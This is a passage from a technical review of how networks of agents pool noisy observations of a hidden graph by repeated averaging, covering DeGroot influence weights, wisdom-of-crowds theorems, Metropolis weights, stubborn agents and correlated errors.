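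Links added within the inaccurate community also raise errors in the other communities, because a member who gains such links listens less to outsiders and so passes on worse estimates to the outsiders who listen to it. The degree formula gives the long-run size of the effect. When all five communities have the same average degree, every agent's error approaches 0.24. If the average degree in the inaccurate community doubles, its share of the neighbour relations rises from a fifth to a third, and every agent's error approaches 0.267.

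Without communication, the average error over the 100 agents would also be 0.24. So when all degrees are equal, communication moves error from the inaccurate agents to the accurate ones without changing the total, while extra links among the inaccurate agents increase the total. The agents take time to reach this state. If one link in twenty leads out of its community and all degrees are equal, the inaccurate community still has an error of about 0.257 after 300 rounds, and the others have an error of about 0.236.

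### Rounding, fixed errors and speed

Neither version rounds the estimates, so neither can show how much pooling improves the wrong-pair rate. Both draw fresh errors, which limits that improvement to the early rounds, and both leave the speed of learning to later work. Under the revised rule, pooling helps considerably early on. After five rounds, an agent in a group of 20 who all talk to one another has an estimate as steady as an average of 17 reports, compared with an average of five for a lone observer.

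Fixed errors would have made the choice of rule matter even more. Under the preprint's rule, nine agents who all talk to one another never correct a fixed error by rounding. Under the revised rule, the weight on an agent's own report falls towards one ninth, and from about the eighteenth round on, every agent's rounded estimate follows the majority of the nine. This reduces the number of wrong pairs in the 50-node example from about 245 to about 24. Correcting fixed errors is the one lasting benefit of a group, but Batista and Costa tested the revised rule only with errors and a score that hide it.

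Both versions generated each communication graph only once for the main experiments. This matters little for the overall error, which depends only on degrees, but more for the results on individual agents, which depend on the odd agent's position and the links around it.

### Later simulations

Costa's group later studied related problems. Batista's master's dissertation, *Opinion dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann on complex networks* (2012), mainly studies agents who average only with neighbours whose opinions are close to their own, and ends by proposing a consensus model for agents whose observations contain errors. In *Knowledge Acquisition* (de Arruda, Silva and colleagues, 2017), the agents are walkers who explore a network of concepts, such as Wikipedia articles on biology and mathematics, and sometimes jump to places near other walkers. The score is the number of nodes the walkers have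 visited between them. The walkers never misperceive a link and do not average anything, so the model cannot show whether pooling observations corrects mistakes.

The later work closest to the original problem comes from research on robot swarms. Crosscombe and Lawry (2021), in *The Impact of Network Connectivity on Collective Learning*, simulated 100 agents learning 100 yes-or-no facts from evidence that is wrong with a fixed probability, the noise level. Each fact could equally be whether a given pair of nodes is linked. They measured the mean absolute error and averaged it over 100 runs for each setting. At noise levels from 0.1 to 0.4, the group's final error was at or below the noise level, sometimes far below. With a noise level of 0.2, scarce evidence and each agent linked to its ten nearest neighbours on a ring, the final error was 0.027.

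This does not contradict the result that averaging leaves the error at $\gamma$, because these agents do not average. They follow a rule that includes something like rounding at every meeting. Each agent holds 0, ½ or 1 for every fact, where ½ means "unknown". When two agents who hold 0 and 1 meet, both move to ½. When an agent at ½ meets one who is sure, it adopts the sure agent's answer. As long as more of the sure agents are right than wrong, undecided agents will adopt the right answer more often, and the majority grows.

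Crosscombe and Lawry found that groups in which everyone could talk to everyone often had larger errors than sparsely connected ones. In the example above, replacing all the ring's links with random ones raised the error from 0.027 to 0.162. This is probably because agents stop gathering evidence on a fact once they are sure of it, so a group that agrees quickly can settle on an early mistake.

In *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe, 2026), an agent's belief is instead the set of complete descriptions of the world that it considers possible. When two agents' sets are similar enough, both agents keep only the descriptions they share. Otherwise, they keep every description that either of them had. Requiring more similarity makes the combined beliefs vaguer. This improved accuracy when most of the group started with wrong beliefs, probably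 because unsure agents go on looking for evidence. The method would be difficult to apply to a whole graph because the number of possible graphs grows from 64 for four nodes to $2^{1225}$ for 50 nodes.

Agents can also copy one another instead of combining their estimates. In Jo and Moon (2015), *Dynamical complexity in the perception-based network formation model*, each of 200 agents has an estimate of the whole network. It knows its own links for certain and guesses the rest. At each step the least accurate agent links to the most accurate one and copies its estimate, except for the entries about the copier's own links. Each copy therefore adds 199 pairs that are certain to be right, 1% of the total. In the simplest case, where the network starts empty, the initial guesses are random and links cost nothing, all 200 agents have a perfect estimate after 398 steps.

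That result depends on two generous assumptions, that agents make no mistakes about their own links and that everyone can see how accurate everyone else is. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) drops the second assumption in 2,301 simulations of scientists who share data and copy parts of one another's theories. The simulated scientists learn patterns in numerical data rather than a graph, and can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data collected so far. Groups that preferred to copy the most successful-looking theories discarded bad theories efficiently, but explored fewer alternatives and missed better ones.

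## Theorems on when repeated averaging converges to the truth

A theorem can cover every communication graph of a given kind, not only the groups that someone chose to simulate. Most of the theorems concern the one-look set-up, in which fresh and fixed errors have the same effect because each agent looks only once. Whether the group converges to the truth then depends on how much weight each agent's report has in the group's final value.

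### The trust matrix

In DeGroot's 1974 model, the entry $T_{ij}$ of the weight matrix $T$ can be read as the share of agent $i$'s trust that goes to agent $j$. Trust need not be mutual, so $T_{ij}$ can be positive while $T_{ji}$ is zero. French (1956) and Harary (1959) had already studied close relatives of the model in their work on social power and status.

If P, Q and R, the three agents in a line, weight themselves and their neighbours equally, the matrix is

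$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\ 0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

After $t$ rounds the estimates are $T^t p(0)$, where $p(0)$ lists the starting estimates. When the unknown is a graph, the same matrix $T$ acts separately on the estimates for each pair of nodes, so a theorem about learning one number applies to each pair.

### When the agents agree

Agents who keep averaging end up with the same value, whatever their starting estimates, if the matrix meets two conditions. Every agent must be reachable from every other along a chain of trust, and the estimates must not cycle rigidly. Golub and Jackson illustrate the cycling with two agents who each adopt the other's estimate and ignore their own:

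$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If two agents each copy the other's estimate, and one starts at 1 and the other at 0, they swap values forever. Wolitzky (2022) shows in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, a lecture at MIT, that P, Q and R would have the same problem if none of them gave any weight to their own estimate. If Q starts at 1 and the others at 0, Q moves to 0 and the others to 1 after one round, and all three return to their starting values after two.

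The condition is that the lengths of all closed loops of trust have no common divisor greater than 1. In both examples, every loop has an even length. An agent that gives some weight to its own estimate adds a loop of length 1, so one such agent is enough to stop the cycling.

The agents come to agree because averaging never takes an estimate outside the current range. As long as the estimates differ, some agent at the bottom of the range trusts someone higher up and moves up, and some agent at the top moves down. The range therefore shrinks within a bounded number of rounds and tends to zero.

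If some agents cannot reach others, the group can split. Any set of agents who trust only one another settles on its own value. Agents outside all such sets end up with a mixture of those values, and their own reports have no long-run influence.

### Where influence weights come from

Suppose the agents agree in the end on $\sum_i s_i\,p_i(0)$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s influence weight. They would agree on the same value if we treated their estimates after one round as the starting point, since the process simply continues. So $s\,p(0)=s\,T\,p(0)$ for any starting estimates, which is possible only if

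$$s=sT,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s_j=\sum_i s_i\,T_{ij}$$

The influence vector $s$ is a left eigenvector of $T$ with eigenvalue 1, and under the two conditions for agreement it is the only such vector whose entries sum to 1. An agent's influence is the sum of the trust it receives, with each agent's trust weighted by that agent's own influence.

The equation is easy to solve when trust is mutual and each agent weights everyone it listens to equally. Let $d_i$ be the number of agents that $i$ listens to, including itself if it does, and let $D$ be the sum of these numbers. Each agent $i$ that listens to agent $j$ gives $j$ a weight of $1/d_i$. If $s_i=d_i/D$ for every $i$, then $i$ contributes $(d_i/D)(1/d_i)=1/D$ to $j$'s influence. Because trust is mutual, $j$ has $d_j$ listeners, so its influence is $d_j/D$, as assumed. Influence is therefore proportional to degree, which gives P, Q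 and R their weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

Degree is a poor guide to influence when trust is unequal. In Wolitzky's main example, agent 1 divides its trust equally among all three agents, agent 2 splits its trust equally between itself and agent 1, and agent 3 gives three quarters to itself and a quarter to agent 2. Their influence weights are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. Agent 3 has more influence than agent 1, even though agent 1 is the only other agent that listens to it, because agent 3 changes its opinion slowly.

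### Growing societies

Golub and Jackson study the final value in a sequence of ever larger societies. They assume that the agents' starting signals are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and all have the true value $\mu$ as their mean. The signals' variances may differ but must stay above some positive minimum. They call a society wise if, for any positive distance, the chance that some agent's final estimate is farther than that from $\mu$ goes to zero as the society grows. They prove that this happens if and only if the largest influence weight goes to zero.

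Both directions follow from the variance of the final value. Signals between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1, so the variance of their weighted average is at most

$$\sum_i s_i^2\ \le\ s_{\max}\sum_i s_i\ =\ s_{\max}$$

If the largest weight $s_{\max}$ tends to zero, so does the variance, and the average converges to its mean $\mu$. If instead some agent's influence stays above a constant $c > 0$, that agent's error alone adds at least $c^2$ times the minimum signal variance, so the final value still varies from one draw of signals to another. Since $s_{\max}^2 \le \sum_i s_i^2 \le s_{\max}$, the effective number of observers, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, lies between $1/s_{\max}$ and $1/s_{\max}^2$, and a society is wise exactly when this number grows without limit.

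With mutual trust and equal weights, the condition is that every agent's share of the total degree must shrink towards zero as the group grows. The Barabási–Albert graphs in Costa's simulations meet it because the largest hub's degree grows roughly as the square root of the number of agents, while the total degree grows in proportion to that number. The hub's share was 12.5% in the group of 20 agents, and would be about 0.5% in a group of 10,000. The condition fails if every newcomer makes four links and always links to the same agent, because that agent's share stays at about one eighth.

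Without mutual trust and equal weights, the obstacle can be a small group that everyone heeds. Suppose that every agent outside a group $B$ gives at least a share $\alpha$ of its trust to members of $B$. By the eigenvector equation, the group's total influence $s_B$ is at least $\alpha$ times the influence of everyone else, $1-s_B$, so

$$s_B\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

whatever the size of the society. If everyone gives at least 10% of their trust to the same three agents, those three have at least 9.1% of the influence between them. The whole society is then worth at most 363 independent observers, even if it has a million members.

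An agent can have great influence even if others place little direct trust in it. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, each follower gives a leader 1% of its trust and keeps the rest for itself, while the leader gives the followers 1% in total. The leader then has half the influence. In another example, each agent in a line gives 80% of its trust to the agent ahead and 20% to the agent behind. The agent at the front ends up with three quarters of the influence, although only one other agent listens to it directly.

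Such a leader gets everyone's attention only through long chains. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* therefore counts trust passed on over any number of rounds, and by that count a society is wise if and only if no group of bounded size keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention. Checking this takes nearly as much work as finding the influence weights. Golub and Jackson also give conditions on direct trust that together guarantee wisdom. No small group may receive vastly more trust than it gives out, and groups above some fixed size must give at least a minimum of trust to the rest of society. Nobody has found conditions that are both easy to interpret and exact. How fast a society agrees doesn't determine whether it is wise, since a group can agree quickly on a wrong value.

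### What the theorem means for links

Reports of links violate the assumption that signals have the truth as their mean. Let $A$ be 1 if a pair is linked and 0 if it is not. A report with error rate $\gamma$ has the mean

$$\gamma+(1-2\gamma)A$$

which is $1-\gamma$ for a link and $\gamma$ for a gap. A wise society converges to this mean and not to the truth, so even with a million observers someone still has to round or rescale the agreed value.

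Rounding also makes the theorem's condition stricter than necessary. Suppose one leader keeps an influence weight of $c$ and the remaining influence is spread thinly over a very large group. When the leader misses a real link, the final value is $(1-c)(1-\gamma)$, which still rounds to "link" as long as

$$c<\frac{\tfrac12-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.2$ the limit is 0.375. The table lists the final values for a real link in such a group and the number of wrong pairs in the 50-node example.

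| Leader's influence weight | Final value if the leader reports the link | Final value if the leader misses it | Wrong pairs after rounding, of 1,225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | about 245 |

A society with a leader at 0.33 is not wise in Golub and Jackson's sense, because its final values depend on what the leader saw, but it still recovers the graph. Above the limit, the group copies the leader's graph, including its mistakes.

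For groups of fixed size, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding bounds the chance that rounding gets a pair wrong:

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(1-2\gamma)^2\,N_{\text{eff}}\Big)$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of observers. For a 95% chance of getting all 1,225 pairs right at $\gamma=0.2$, it is enough to have an effective number of 57, the same figure that the bound for repeated questions gave. A society that gives 10% of its trust to three agents could be worth up to 363, so it may well pass. For this purpose a small prominent group does far less damage than the theorem suggests.

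### Unequal error rates

If agents have different error rates, their reports have different means, so Golub and Jackson's theorem does not apply. The variance argument still shows that, as the largest influence weight tends to zero, the final value approaches $\bar\gamma+(1-2\bar\gamma)A$, where $\bar\gamma=\sum_i s_i\gamma_i$ is the average error rate weighted by influence. Rounding then recovers the graph if $\bar\gamma$ stays below one half, even if some agents are wrong more often than right.

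Agents who know their own error rates can rescale their reports before anyone averages. The rescaled reports have the truth as their mean and differ only in variance, which is $\gamma_i(1-\gamma_i)/(1-2\gamma_i)^2$. Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025) study signals of this kind in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*. In their model, each agent chooses how much weight to keep on its own estimate so as to make its final estimate as accurate as possible. They prove that in every equilibrium in which no agent ignores the others entirely, each agent gets the estimate that the best possible weighting of all the signals would give.

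For P, Q and R with error rates of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, the ideal weights are about 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. The group reaches them if P and R keep weighting themselves and Q equally while Q gives itself a weight of 89%. The variance of the final estimate is then 0.116, compared with 0.141 for Q alone and 0.240 if Q also weights itself and its neighbours equally. So Q, who always lost from raw averaging, can gain from averaging with less accurate neighbours. But Q has to know all three error rates to find the right weight.

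Learning from experience whom to trust may not solve the problem. In Eger (2018), *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, agents discuss one topic after another, learn the truth after each, and increase their trust in anyone whose estimate was close. When some agents are biased, the agreed value is generally a mixture of biased and unbiased starting estimates, and with enough biased agents it can be arbitrarily far from the truth. Suppose P, Q and R could check many of their first reports and trusted one another in proportion to the number that were right. Q would get a weight of 0.39 and the other two 0.30 each, so P and R could still outvote Q whenever they made the same mistake.

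### Double counting

Averaging once follows Bayes' rule if the signals are normally distributed and independent and the agent weights each one by its precision (one divided by its variance). In later rounds, the agent makes a mistake if it treats its neighbours' new estimates as fresh information, because they include its own earlier report and others it has already heard. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this persuasion bias and show that it makes an agent's influence depend on its connections as well as its accuracy.

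For example, suppose P, Q and R have equal error rates. After one round Q has heard all three reports and gives each a weight of 1/3. Q should stop there, and P and R should copy Q. Instead, Q averages again with P and R, whose estimates now each give half their weight to Q's own report. Q's weight on that report rises from 0.33 to 0.44 in the second round and settles at 3/7, or about 0.43. The loss is slight here, since the final average is about as accurate as an average of 2.9 reports instead of 3.

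As Golub and Jackson report, DeMarzo and colleagues also proved that a group of fixed size pools its information perfectly only if its weights satisfy a condition that slight changes can break. Golub and Jackson's theorem is partly a response to this pessimistic result. Large societies can get arbitrarily close to the mean signal without ever pooling perfectly, because double counting does little harm when it adds little weight to any one person's report.

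Agents don't avoid double counting by trusting their own estimates more over time. In a rule Wolitzky describes, they put a weight of $\lambda_t$ on the usual average and $1-\lambda_t$ on their own last estimate, where $\lambda_t$ falls with $t$. The influence weights stay the same, since $s=sT$ implies $s\,[(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_t T]=s$. The group moves towards the same value as under the usual averaging, but more slowly, and if $\lambda_t$ falls fast enough it never gets there.

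DeMarzo and colleagues also show that opinions on many separate issues come to line up along a single spectrum. For P, Q and R, the longest-lasting disagreement has P and R on opposite sides of the agreed value and Q in the middle, for every pair of nodes on which P and R started out apart. Late in the process, the three agents' graphs would look like two opposing camps with Q in between, even though all the original errors were independent.

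### Agents who start with no information

Observers of a large hidden graph may well divide the work so that only a few look at any given pair of nodes. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) extends DeGroot's model to this situation. Agents without an estimate stay silent, and their neighbours ignore them. As soon as such an agent has informed neighbours, it adopts the average of their estimates. An estimate therefore spreads first by copying, and averaging starts where two different estimates meet.

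Each report counts in the averaging once for every copy made as it spread, so an observer's influence is roughly the share of the group, weighted by degree, that is closer to that observer than to any other. Golub and Jackson's condition on degrees therefore no longer guarantees convergence to the truth. Banerjee and colleagues construct a network in which a branching tree connects to a huge ring like the spokes of a wheel, and no agent has more than three neighbours. When there are a few observers at random positions, the report of the one nearest to a spoke reaches the tree and travels out along all the other spokes before the other observers' reports can spread. As the network grows, that observer's influence approaches 1, so the group's estimate for the pair of nodes in question becomes no more accurate than a single observer's.

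The rule does much better on more typical networks. Banerjee and colleagues prove that in random networks where agents mostly link to others nearby, the variance of the final value is on average at most a constant multiple of the best possible, even with a few long-range links added. They also simulated the rule on the real advice networks of 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, with 216 households on average. When they placed between 2 and 30 observers at random, the rule lost an average of 22.4% of the information. With that loss, nine observers would be about as informative as seven without it, and the number of wrong pairs in the 50-node example would rise from about 24 to about 41.

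The loss is larger when observers are close together. With 20 observers in only three neighbourhoods of a village, it was 34.4%, because the neighbours of an observer in the middle of a cluster are already observers themselves. In an example chosen to show this effect, eight observers in two clusters on a ring of 300 agents report three 1s and five 0s. The final value is about 0.75 or 0.97, depending on how far apart the clusters are. If these were reports about a link, the group would round to "link" even though most of the observers reported no link.

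### Small departures from the rule

Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* that convergence to the truth depends heavily on every agent following the rule. If one agent in a connected group never changes its estimate, all the others converge to that agent's value. Amir and colleagues call such an agent a bot, but a stubborn colleague has the same effect. If the agent sticks to its own first reports, everyone ends up with its graph, which has 245 wrong pairs in the 50-node example. If one agent always perceives its neighbours' estimates as slightly higher than they are, the whole group drifts upwards without end, or up to 1 if estimates are capped there.

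These results describe the limit of infinitely many rounds, which the estimates can approach slowly. Suppose 1,000 agents all weight one another equally and have settled at 0.2 for a pair that is not linked. A bot that insists on a link needs about 470 rounds to move the others above one half, and after 50 rounds they have reached only 0.24. If one agent instead adds 0.01 to everything it hears, the same shift takes about 30,000 rounds. A single deviant therefore has little effect on a group that stops talking after a few dozen rounds, unless that agent is a hub.

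Amir and colleagues propose a modified rule for groups that keep averaging for longer. An agent compares its previous estimate with the average of its neighbours' and keeps it if the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it moves its estimate just far enough to be within $\varepsilon$ of that average. (For technical reasons, the previous estimate is the one from two rounds earlier.) Because agents ignore small differences, a bot can mislead only agents within a certain distance of it. Amir and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\varepsilon$, all but a bounded number of agents end up close to the mean signal with high probability. This holds with a bounded number of bots, even if all the other agents misperceive their neighbours by up to $0.9\varepsilon$. For links, estimates need only be within $\tfrac12-\gamma$ of the mean signal, or 0.3 at an error rate of 0.2, because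 rounding them then gives the right answer.

The proof requires that no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours and that the number of agents within $r$ steps of an agent grows more slowly than $e^{r^a}$ for every positive $a$. A grid meets both conditions, but networks with random long-range links, which resemble real social networks more closely, do not, because the number of agents within $r$ steps grows exponentially in $r$.

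*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* describes a wider class of rules in which an agent's new estimate never falls when a neighbour's rises, and shifts by the same amount when all its neighbours' estimates shift together. One example is an average that leaves out the few highest and few lowest estimates. This could reduce the bias in reports of links. If eight of an agent's ten neighbours report a link and two do not, the plain average is 0.8, but leaving out the two highest and two lowest gives 1. Economists have proved that some of these rules keep large societies wise, but only under technical conditions on the network. It is not known whether the result extends to sparse random networks or to networks made up of communities.

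## Theorems on network shape, weights and shared errors in groups of fixed size

The theorem on large societies describes what happens as a group grows without limit. For a group of 20 or 50 observers, a more useful question is how much of their information the averaging preserves.

### What a group is worth

If every agent's observation has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors are independent, the value the group agrees on has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$. An equally weighted average of $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ such observations has the same variance, so $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ is the group's effective number of observers.

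Suppose that each agent keeps half the weight for its own estimate and divides the other half equally among its neighbours. Its influence is then proportional to its number of neighbours $k_i$, and with $n$ agents

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i k_i\big)^2}{\sum_i k_i^2}=\frac{n}{1+c^2}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the numbers of neighbours divided by their mean. Ordinary variation costs little. In a random communication graph like Batista and Costa's, with 50 agents and an average of 9.4 neighbours, $c^2$ is about 0.09 and the group is worth about 46 observers.

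A star is an extreme case. One agent at the centre exchanges estimates with 49 outer agents, who have no contact with one another. The numbers of neighbours add up to 98, so the centre holds 49/98, or half, of the influence:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{98^2}{49^2+49\cdot 1^2}=3.92$$

If the 50 agents look once at every pair of nodes with $\gamma=0.2$, they do even worse after rounding than the effective number suggests. The centre holds half the influence, so when it is wrong about a pair, the agreed value rounds to the wrong answer unless all 49 outer agents are right. That happens about twice in 100,000 cases, and even then the result is a tie. The wrong-pair rate therefore stays at about 0.2, or 245 of the 1,225 pairs, whereas four observers with equal weights would get about 10% wrong. The effective number measures squared error, and it overrates how well such a group does after rounding.

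On a ring, where each agent talks to the two beside it, every influence weight is 1/50. The rounded value is a majority vote of all 50 agents and is wrong about one time in a million. The group then has a 99.8% chance of getting the whole hidden graph right.

The star does better if each agent gives itself only as much weight as it gives each neighbour. The centre's influence then falls to 0.34, the group is as accurate as 8.1 independent observers, and it gets about 4% of pairs wrong.

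### How fast a group agrees

The star agrees much sooner than the ring. Any disagreement among the agents is a sum of patterns, each of which keeps its shape and shrinks in every round by a fixed factor, an eigenvalue of the weight matrix. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to full agreement, which doesn't shrink. The second-largest in absolute value, $\lambda_2$, corresponds to the pattern of disagreement that shrinks most slowly, so in the long run disagreement shrinks as $|\lambda_2|^t$. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2023) use $\lambda_2$ to measure speed in *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning*.

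With half the weight kept on oneself, $\lambda_2$ is 0.5 in the star. Each outer agent moves halfway to the centre in every round, so the gap between any two outer agents halves. On the ring,

$$\lambda_2=\tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\frac{2\pi}{50}\Big)\approx 0.996$$

The persistent pattern of disagreement on the ring is a single wave, with estimates too high on one side and too low on the other. Each agent's estimate is almost the same as its neighbours', so averaging changes it little, and the disagreement takes about 175 rounds to halve. It falls to 1% of its starting size in 7 rounds on the star and nearly 1,200 on the ring.

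Agents can reach agreement quickly without losing accuracy. If all 50 agents talk to one another, they halve their disagreement in about one round and still have equal influence.

Agents on the ring benefit from averaging before they agree. After three rounds, each agent's estimate is already as accurate as an average over 4.4 observers, and rounding it gives about 107 wrong pairs, less than half the number in the star. The estimate is as accurate as an average over 8 observers after ten rounds, and over about 25 after a hundred.

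Cheng and colleagues study groups whose members weight each neighbour by a power of that neighbour's degree. In one example, a single hub is linked to everyone, and the other agents have about one link each among themselves. With equal weights, the hub's influence tends to one third as the group grows, so the group is never worth more than nine observers. With weights of one divided by degree, the hub's influence tends to zero. In a second example, the hub has far fewer links and would lose its influence under equal weights, but weighting neighbours by the square of their degree raises the hub's influence to one half.

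Favouring well-connected agents can speed up agreement or slow it down. With one well-connected group and one poorly connected group, agreement is fast when either group has most of the influence and slowest when their influence is roughly balanced. With two well-connected groups that have little contact with each other, favouring them very strongly slows agreement, because the two groups first have to agree with each other.

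### Weights that preserve the group mean

In a star network, each outer agent has only one neighbour, so no rule for choosing among neighbours can help it, but changing how much weight it gives that neighbour can.

The rows of a weight matrix always sum to one. The column for agent $j$ lists the weights that all agents, including $j$, give to $j$. If every column also sums to one, each estimate counts as much in the group's total after a round as before, so the group mean never changes. When the agents agree, their shared estimate is therefore that mean.

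Xiao, Boyd and Lall (2005), in *A Scheme for Robust Distributed Sensor Fusion Based on Average Consensus*, give a simple local rule with this property, which they call Metropolis weights. Two linked agents $i$ and $j$ give each other the weight

$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\max(k_i,k_j)}$$

and each agent keeps whatever is left for itself. An agent needs to know only how many neighbours its own neighbours have. Since $i$ gives $j$ the same weight as $j$ gives $i$, whatever one gains from the exchange the other loses.

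For P, Q and R, with Q in the middle, the rule gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\ 0&\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose P reports a link and the other two do not. The estimates start at 1, 0 and 0, then become 0.67, 0.33 and 0, then 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. They always add up to 1, and each approaches 1/3. If the agents weighted themselves and their neighbours equally, they would settle on 2/7 instead.

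Xiao and colleagues considered wireless sensors that each take one noisy measurement of the same quantity. A central computer that received all the data would average the measurements, with an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. With the Metropolis weights, every sensor reaches the same estimate by communicating only with its neighbours. In a simulation with 50 sensors and 200 links, the estimates converged much faster with these weights than with a simpler rule that gives every link the weight $1/n$.

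Xiao and colleagues also prove that the sensors still reach the group mean when links fail, as long as the links that keep coming back are enough to connect them all. If sensors instead weight themselves and their neighbours equally while links come and go, the value they reach depends on the order in which the links fail. Under the original method, if neighbours send each other rounded numbers, their adjustments are no longer equal and opposite, and the mean drifts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that each pair of neighbours agree on a single rounded difference and both use it.

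The table compares groups of 50 agents with one look each and $\gamma=0.2$.

| Communication graph and weights | Largest influence weight | Effective number of observers | Expected wrong pairs, of 1,225 | Rounds to halve disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, half on oneself | 0.50 | 3.92 | 245 | 1 |
| Star, Metropolis weights | 0.02 | 50 | 0.002 | 34 |
| Ring, half on oneself | 0.02 | 50 | 0.002 | 175 |
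| All linked, half on oneself | 0.02 | 50 | 0.002 | 1 |

The star now reaches full accuracy but takes 34 times as long to halve its disagreement. The centre gives everyone, including itself, a weight of 1/50, so it has the exact group mean after one round. Each outer agent, however, gives its own estimate a weight of 98%. For the first 35 rounds, an outer agent's own report has more than half the weight in its estimate, so the estimate rounds to that report and the agent corrects none of its 245 mistakes.

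### Unequal accuracy

Equal influence is best only when the agents are equally accurate. In *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) study when social influence makes a group more accurate than the plain average of its members' first estimates. They give each agent its own variance $\sigma_i^2$, so the group's final variance is $\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2$. Their theorems assume that every estimate is unbiased, which is true of link reports only after rescaling.

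When all variances are equal, influence can never improve on the plain average, because equal weights already give the smallest possible sum of squares. When the variances differ, the best influence weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. Influence also improves on the plain average, without being ideal, if more accurate agents have more of it but not too much more. For every agent $i$ that is more accurate than agent $j$, the condition is

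$$1\le\frac{s_i}{s_j}\le\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

with the weights not all equal. If influence instead runs in the opposite order to accuracy, it always does harm.

Agents P, Q and R, with error rates of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, illustrate both results. After rescaling, a report has variance 1.31 for P and R and 0.14 for Q, and the plain average of the three has variance 0.307. With Q in the middle, averaging with equally weighted neighbours reduces this to 0.240, as before. If Q and P swap places, the variance rises to 0.360, so whether the same three agents gain or lose from communicating on the same graph depends on who is in the middle.

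Giving accurate agents more influence is not enough by itself, as the star shows. Suppose that the outer agents have an error rate of 0.2 and the agents average rescaled reports, keeping half the weight for themselves. The centre then has half the influence, and the variance is lower than that of the plain average only if the centre's error rate is below about 0.024. At that error rate the two variances are equal, but the star would get about 15 pairs wrong after rounding and the plain average almost none, so lower variance doesn't guarantee fewer wrong pairs when one agent has so much weight.

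An agent's influence also depends on how far it resists the others. If agent $i$ keeps a share $z_i$ of the weight for itself, its influence is proportional to

$$\frac{c_i}{1-z_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the influence it would have if nobody kept any weight for themselves. In networks where every agent receives as much weight as it gives, Tian and colleagues prove that the group reaches the best possible variance exactly when $1-z_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, so that accurate agents yield least. In uneven networks, stubbornness among the accurate agents is neither necessary nor sufficient for an improvement. An inaccurate agent in a central position can still have too much influence.

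### Choosing how much to listen

Como and colleagues use the same formula in a model where agents choose their own self-weights. As long as no agent ignores the others, they all reach the same final estimate, so they share the same goal. The best self-weights satisfy $1-z_i=\alpha c_i\sigma_i^2$ for some positive constant $\alpha$, so the solutions form a line. An agent should give more weight to the others' estimates the more central it is and the less accurate it is.

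The agents can get stuck in one way, when two equally accurate agents ignore everybody else. Neither gains by being the only one to start listening, because it would end up with the other's estimate, which is no better than its own. Como and colleagues prove that if agents revise their self-weights one at a time, in random order, and choose at random among equally good options, they escape this situation and approach the line of best solutions with probability one.

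In the paper's example with four agents, the most central agent is also the least accurate. In one simulated run, it ended with a self-weight of 0.43, and the other three ended at about 0.7. The benefit of the self-weights is small because the agents' accuracies are similar. The variance of the final estimate is 0.0272, compared with 0.0298 if no agent kept any weight for itself and 0.0283 for the plain average.

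In the sensor network of Xiao and colleagues, agents don't need to know one another's accuracy, because they run two averages at once. Each agent starts one average with its precision, $1/\sigma_i^2$, and the other with its precision times its measurement. Both averages use Metropolis weights, and an agent's estimate at any time is the second divided by the first. The common factor $1/n$ cancels in this ratio, so every agent's estimate converges to the best weighted estimate. P, Q and R would reach the ideal variance of 0.116 this way, although each knows only its own error rate.

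### Hostile ties

Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, allow negative weights, which make an agent move away from a neighbour's estimate. With some patterns of negative weights, the agents still agree and the expected value is still the truth, but an agent can have negative influence. In one example with three agents, the influence weights are −0.12, 0.78 and 0.34, and the agent with negative influence has six times the variance of each of the others. The variance of the group's estimate is 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the plain average. The best weights for independent errors are all positive, with a small weight on the noisy agent, and would reduce the variance to 0.46.

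With stronger hostility, the group splits into two camps that settle on numbers of equal size and opposite sign. In an example where the truth is 5, the final estimate averages −1.96 for one agent and 1.96 for each of the other two. The mean over all three is therefore about 0.65, far from the truth, although its variance across sets of measurements falls from 1.44 to 0.10.

For a hidden graph, one could code a link as 1 and no link as −1, and round at zero. The two camps would then hold opposite graphs, so exactly one camp would be right about each pair of nodes.

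### Shared errors

Razaq and Altafini also drop the assumption of independent errors. The variance of the plain average of $n$ estimates is the sum of their $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$. If all estimates have variance $\sigma^2$ and every two have correlation $\rho$, this is

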